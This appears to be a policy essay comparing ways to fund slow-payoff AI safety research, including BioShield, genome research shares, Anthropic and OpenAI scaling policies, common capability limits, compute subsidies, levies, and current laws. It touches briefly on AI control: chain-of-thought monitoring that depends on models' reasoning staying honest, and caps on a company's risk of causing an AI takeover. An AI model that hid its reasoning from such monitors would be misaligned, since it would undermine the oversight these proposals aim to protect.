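In 2004 Congress set aside a fixed $5.6 billion for Project BioShield to buy biodefence drugs and vaccines over ten years. The government could promise to buy products that were still in development, so companies would invest in them without worrying that politicians would lose interest before they were ready.

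The first large contract, worth $877.5 million, went to VaxGen, a small company, for a new anthrax vaccine. VaxGen missed a deadline, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006. The government mostly paid companies on delivery, and they struggled to finance the years of development beforehand, while much of the fund remained unspent. Congress then moved roughly $2 billion of it to other purposes, including pandemic influenza, earlier stages of product development and basic research.

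Some of those transfers were reasonable, and a few moved money towards slower work. But they also show that Congress can take money out of a ten-year reserve through any later spending law. A large unspent balance is an obvious target, and a reserve for slow-payoff research would have one if researchers were paid only after producing results. When the ten years ended, Congress authorised up to $2.8 billion for the next five years but returned to approving the money annually. It provided about $255 million in the first year, less than half the yearly average it had authorised.

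Of these three arrangements, the genome share comes closest to what slow-payoff safety research would need. It grows with the programme whose risks it funds research on, and anyone who suspends it has to explain why. The AIDS share shows that a similar share for AI would have to define eligible research more narrowly than "safety".

### Gates at Anthropic and OpenAI

A gate is a rule that forbids training, using or releasing a model until specified safety evidence exists. Gates give a company a reason to spend money on producing that evidence, but they don't reserve money for it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies whose policies contain capability thresholds, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta.

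Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels of danger and set safeguards for each level, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its safety measures fell behind. Anthropic suggested at the time that a later level might require methods nobody had yet invented, such as using interpretability to show that a model was unlikely to do something catastrophic. Such a requirement could have been a strong reason to fund slow-payoff research.

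Anthropic's third level of safeguards, which it first applied to a model in May 2025, had more ordinary requirements. The main measures were filters against requests for help with dangerous weapons and better protection against theft of the model's weights, both of which are useful near-term work.

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy around roadmaps for its safety work and regular reports on risk, and dropped its promise to pause. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Since Amodei estimates that the leading US companies are often only a few months apart, that condition could excuse Anthropic from pausing most of the time. The policy now offers the least protection in a close race, when slow-payoff research most needs it.

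One argument for dropping the promise to pause is that if Anthropic paused alone, less careful companies might take the lead, and its researchers might lose access to the most advanced models. Anthropic still delayed training for at least six weeks later that year, so dropping the promise did not end its willingness to wait. However, a roadmap that the company can rewrite gives a five-year project little security.

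OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the risks of a model with "High" capability in a dangerous area before releasing it. A model that reaches the "Critical" level also needs safeguards during development. An internal group recommends safeguards, the company's leaders can accept or reject its advice, and a board committee oversees the leaders. The April 2025 version also allowed OpenAI to relax its requirements, subject to some conditions, if a rival released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Competition can therefore weaken both companies' requirements.

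The evidence for passing such a gate may be a safety case, which Bengio and colleagues describe as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risks will stay within acceptable limits. Aviation and medical-device companies already write them. The developer has to make the argument, so a regulator doesn't have to prove that the model is dangerous. The argument is easy to make for weak models because they can't do much harm. As models improve, developers can no longer rely on these limitations and need better evidence about the models' aims, which years of alignment research could help provide.

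### Common limits and Amodei's bill

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that all developers agree not to train models beyond a common capability limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a concrete milestone. He gave a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring as an example, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026).

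Pachocki would set the limits partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI reports its logarithm. If this is the natural logarithm, as is usual, a value of 0.69 means the model gives the correct next piece a geometric-average probability of about 50%. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 (37%) and GPT-4 about 0.91 (40%). Pachocki expects important new abilities at around 0.68 to 0.70, though Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) describes this range as an extrapolation, not his proposed limit.

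The measure has a serious gap because it covers pretraining but not the gains companies make afterwards by training models to reason. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differed little in perplexity. A limit based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed the large gains in capability between them. Pachocki acknowledges the gap and wants to combine perplexity with other measures. Scores are also hard to compare between companies, because OpenAI tests its models on its own internal code.

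His milestone is more promising for slow-payoff research than most gates. Chain-of-thought monitoring works only while a model's written reasoning remains readable and honest. Nobody has a proven replacement, and finding one may require a much better understanding of what happens inside a model. If every developer had to wait for a replacement, they would all have a reason to fund the research needed to find it.

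In a post on 30 November, Altman and Brockman supported common limits and wrote that developers should demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each threshold. They said OpenAI's own September pause had put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke it. No other company appears to have signed up.

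Amodei wants similar gates in law. His June 2026 proposal in *Policy on the AI Exponential* would require outside testing of large models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that speeds up the other three. The government could block the release of a model that failed. In November he called for power to block training as well when a model's capabilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety.

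He also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. That is enough time to test a model and fix some problems, but only a small part of the time a five-year project needs.

InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports Amodei's argument that one company backing out of its voluntary commitments would be enough to endanger the public. Anthropic's own retreat in February supports his point that such commitments are fragile. A law would be harder to abandon and would also bind rivals. None of the published outlines of his proposals includes a minimum for research spending, so the proposals' effect on slow-payoff work would depend on the requirements set at the gates.

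### Do gates pay for slow research?

A company that must meet a safety requirement before it can proceed has good reason to buy the cheapest evidence that will satisfy it. If a filter and a week of tests are enough, the company will pay for only those. The requirement can lead it to fund slow-payoff research only if no quick method will do, the company knows this years ahead, and it believes the requirement won't be dropped or weakened.

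Suppose a company expects to reach a limit in two years and will then need a monitoring method that takes five years to develop. Even if it starts today, it will have to stop at the limit for three years. Its managers might fund the research, but they would have a strong reason to argue that a weaker method was good enough. If they had known about the requirement three years earlier, they could have finished on time. Slow-payoff research therefore benefits most from gates that are announced long before any model reaches them.

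The AI Futures Project accepts that its own preferred system may not reward slow-payoff research enough. In that system, outside experts estimate the risk that each company creates, and the government might cap each company's chance of causing an AI takeover at about 1% a month. Even this limit would allow great danger, since three companies at the cap would bring the total chance to 40% after about 17 months. A company could stay below the cap by adding monitors, withdrawing a suspicious model or using a safer design, but research that pays off in five years would not lower this month's estimate.

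In the drug industry, companies spend billions on the trials that regulators require for approval. This requirement creates demand for evidence about particular products, but public agencies still pay for much of the basic biology behind them. Budish and colleagues found that companies started fewer cancer trials when the evidence took longer to collect. This suggests that companies may respond to a slow approval process by choosing a different product rather than by funding slow research.

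AI developers have fewer ways around a gate on general capability, since they are all trying to build more capable models. A gate that applied to all of them would also remove the disadvantage of acting alone. In the example of two firms that each considered moving 10% of their budget to research, each would gain 2.4 points if both moved. If neither could advance without the research, both would have to move the money or stop advancing.

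But each company would still prefer the other to pay for a method that opened the gate for both. Combining a gate with a required share of spending would work better than either rule alone, because the gate would make the results valuable and the spending requirement would stop companies from waiting for someone else to produce them.

### Cheaper chips, taxes and levies

Governments could also change the price of safety research. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model companies that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. A company that uses *P* units of compute for performance and *S* units for safety achieves

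*p* = *B* × *P*ᵝ and *s* = *A* × *S*ᵅ × *p*⁻ᶿ

Here *p* is performance, and *s* is the odds that the company avoids causing a disaster, so *s* = 4 means an 80% chance of avoiding one. *A* and *B* measure how productive the company is at each kind of work, while *α* and *β* measure how quickly extra compute helps. The safety tax is *θ*, and when it is high, a more capable system is much harder to make safe. Each company's chance of winning the race is its share of total performance.

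Suppose compute gets cheaper and a company doubles both *P* and *S*. If *α*, *β* and *θ* are all 0.5, its chance of avoiding a disaster rises from 80% to about 83%. If *θ* is 2 instead, the chance falls to about 74%, because the extra performance increases the risk more than the extra safety work reduces it. Jensen and colleagues found that cheaper compute makes a race between two identical companies safer only when *θ* is less than *α*/*β*.

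Subsidising one company can reduce safety. A modest discount may lead it to improve performance faster than safety, while its rival neglects safety to keep up. In one set of simulations, one company was twice as productive as the other at improving performance, and any subsidised company paid half price for compute. When the safety tax was high, the safest policy was to subsidise neither. A discount large enough to leave the rival unable to compete did increase safety, because the favoured company could then win the race without neglecting safety. That result assumes that a company wants only to win and gains nothing from building better AI sooner.

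Helping the more careful company doesn't reliably improve safety. It is usually the better choice if the rival believes that safety is almost effortless, at least when only the winner can cause a disaster. If the two companies differ only a little in how hard they think safety is, the same help can reduce safety. When they differ in how much a disaster would hurt them, it is often better to subsidise the less careful one, because the careful company will not sacrifice much safety to keep up.

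In a summary of *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, Jensen suggests that a discount for companies that pass a safety audit would probably work much better than a general discount. This would avoid paying for performance alone, but it has the same weakness as a gate, because an audit of today's model rewards near-term work. Slow-payoff research might gain more from free compute for universities and nonprofits. They don't compete to sell frontier models, so there would be much less danger of a rival cutting corners in response, which is the main danger in the paper's model.

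Law professors Mirit Eyal and Yonathan Arbel argue that tax policy could be a powerful way to encourage safer AI, according to TaxProf Blog's *Eyal & Arbel* (2025). The subsidy might have to be large. In the two-firm example, a firm that did the research alone lost 5 points to its rival and got back 1.2, so a tax credit would have to repay more than three-quarters of the cost. The main US research credit is worth at most 20% of a company's qualifying spending above a base amount, and it applies equally to capabilities research. A credit only for safety would encourage companies to relabel their human-feedback teams as safety research.

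A levy avoids the problem of going first because every company pays it. Gan notes that Charles Jones has raised the idea of taxing GPUs to fund safety research. A 1% levy on Anthropic's compute and infrastructure spending in the first half of 2026 would have raised almost $90 million. At that rate, Anthropic alone would pay nearly $180 million a year, about a third of what the eleven philanthropic funders gave in 2025. A public agency could spend the money on slow-payoff projects even if they wouldn't improve any company's next product.

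Money raised by a levy can still be spent badly or not at all. From 1983, US nuclear utilities paid a tenth of a cent per kilowatt-hour for permanent disposal of their waste. The government never opened the planned site, and a court made it stop collecting the fee in 2014, with tens of billions of dollars unspent. A research levy would need an agency that awarded grants every year and did not depend on one controversial project.

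### What the law requires now

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar aims. Amodei describes both, along with Illinois's SB 315, as transparency laws. None of them requires a company to spend a set amount on safety research or to publish what it spends.

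The EU's AI Act goes further on testing, requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks, report incidents and protect the models from theft. Companies that sign the accompanying Code of Practice also promise to give the people responsible for managing these risks enough staff, money and compute. Of these rules, this promise comes closest to requiring companies to spend money, but it doesn't specify an amount and concerns the risks of the company's own models, so a company could comply fully without funding any research on supervising future systems.

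In May 2026 OpenAI published a document explaining how its existing practices matched the California law and the EU code. If companies can meet most of the requirements with work they already do, the rules will preserve that work without adding much to it.

These laws already require companies to describe their safety practices. Legislators could extend them modestly by requiring companies to publish audited totals of the compute and staff time they give to slow-payoff projects. Recruits and investors could then see whether a company was cutting that work.

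The table applies the five tests to the main mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Share of what | Eligible work | Duration | Who verifies | Who can suspend it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-third call by Bengio and colleagues | AI research budgets | Nine broad areas of safety and ethics | Not stated | Nobody | Each company or funder |
| Compute minimum proposed by the AI Futures Project | All of a company's compute, from about 5% to 25% | Published safety research, or compute given to safety nonprofits | Until the government changes it | Outside auditors | The government |
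| Genome ethics share | At least 5% of the genome institute's budget | Ethical, legal and social research | In law since 1993 | The institute, which answers to Congress | The director, by certifying a lack of good proposals, or Congress |
| AIDS research share | About 10% of the NIH budget | Work that NIH classed as AIDS research | Early 1990s to 2015 | NIH | NIH |
| Project BioShield | A fixed $5.6 billion | Buying drugs and vaccines against attacks | Ten years from 2004 | Government departments and Congress | Congress, which moved about $2 billion |
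| Anthropic's scaling policy | No share | Safeguards, and plans in its roadmaps | Until Anthropic changes it | Mainly Anthropic | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | No share | Safeguards for models that reach a threshold | Until OpenAI changes it | An internal group and a board committee | OpenAI's leaders |
| Pachocki's common limits | No share | Whatever achieves the monitoring milestone | Until developers reach the milestone | Not stated | Not stated |
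| Amodei's proposed law | No share | Testing, security and other work needed to pass | Until Congress changes it | Government agencies or licensed testers | Congress |
| Compute discount for passing an audit | The price of compute | Whatever passes the audit | As long as the discount lasts | The auditor | Whoever pays for the discount |
| California, New York and EU laws | No share | Mainly disclosure, with testing and risk reduction in the EU | Until legislators change them | State and EU authorities | Legislators |
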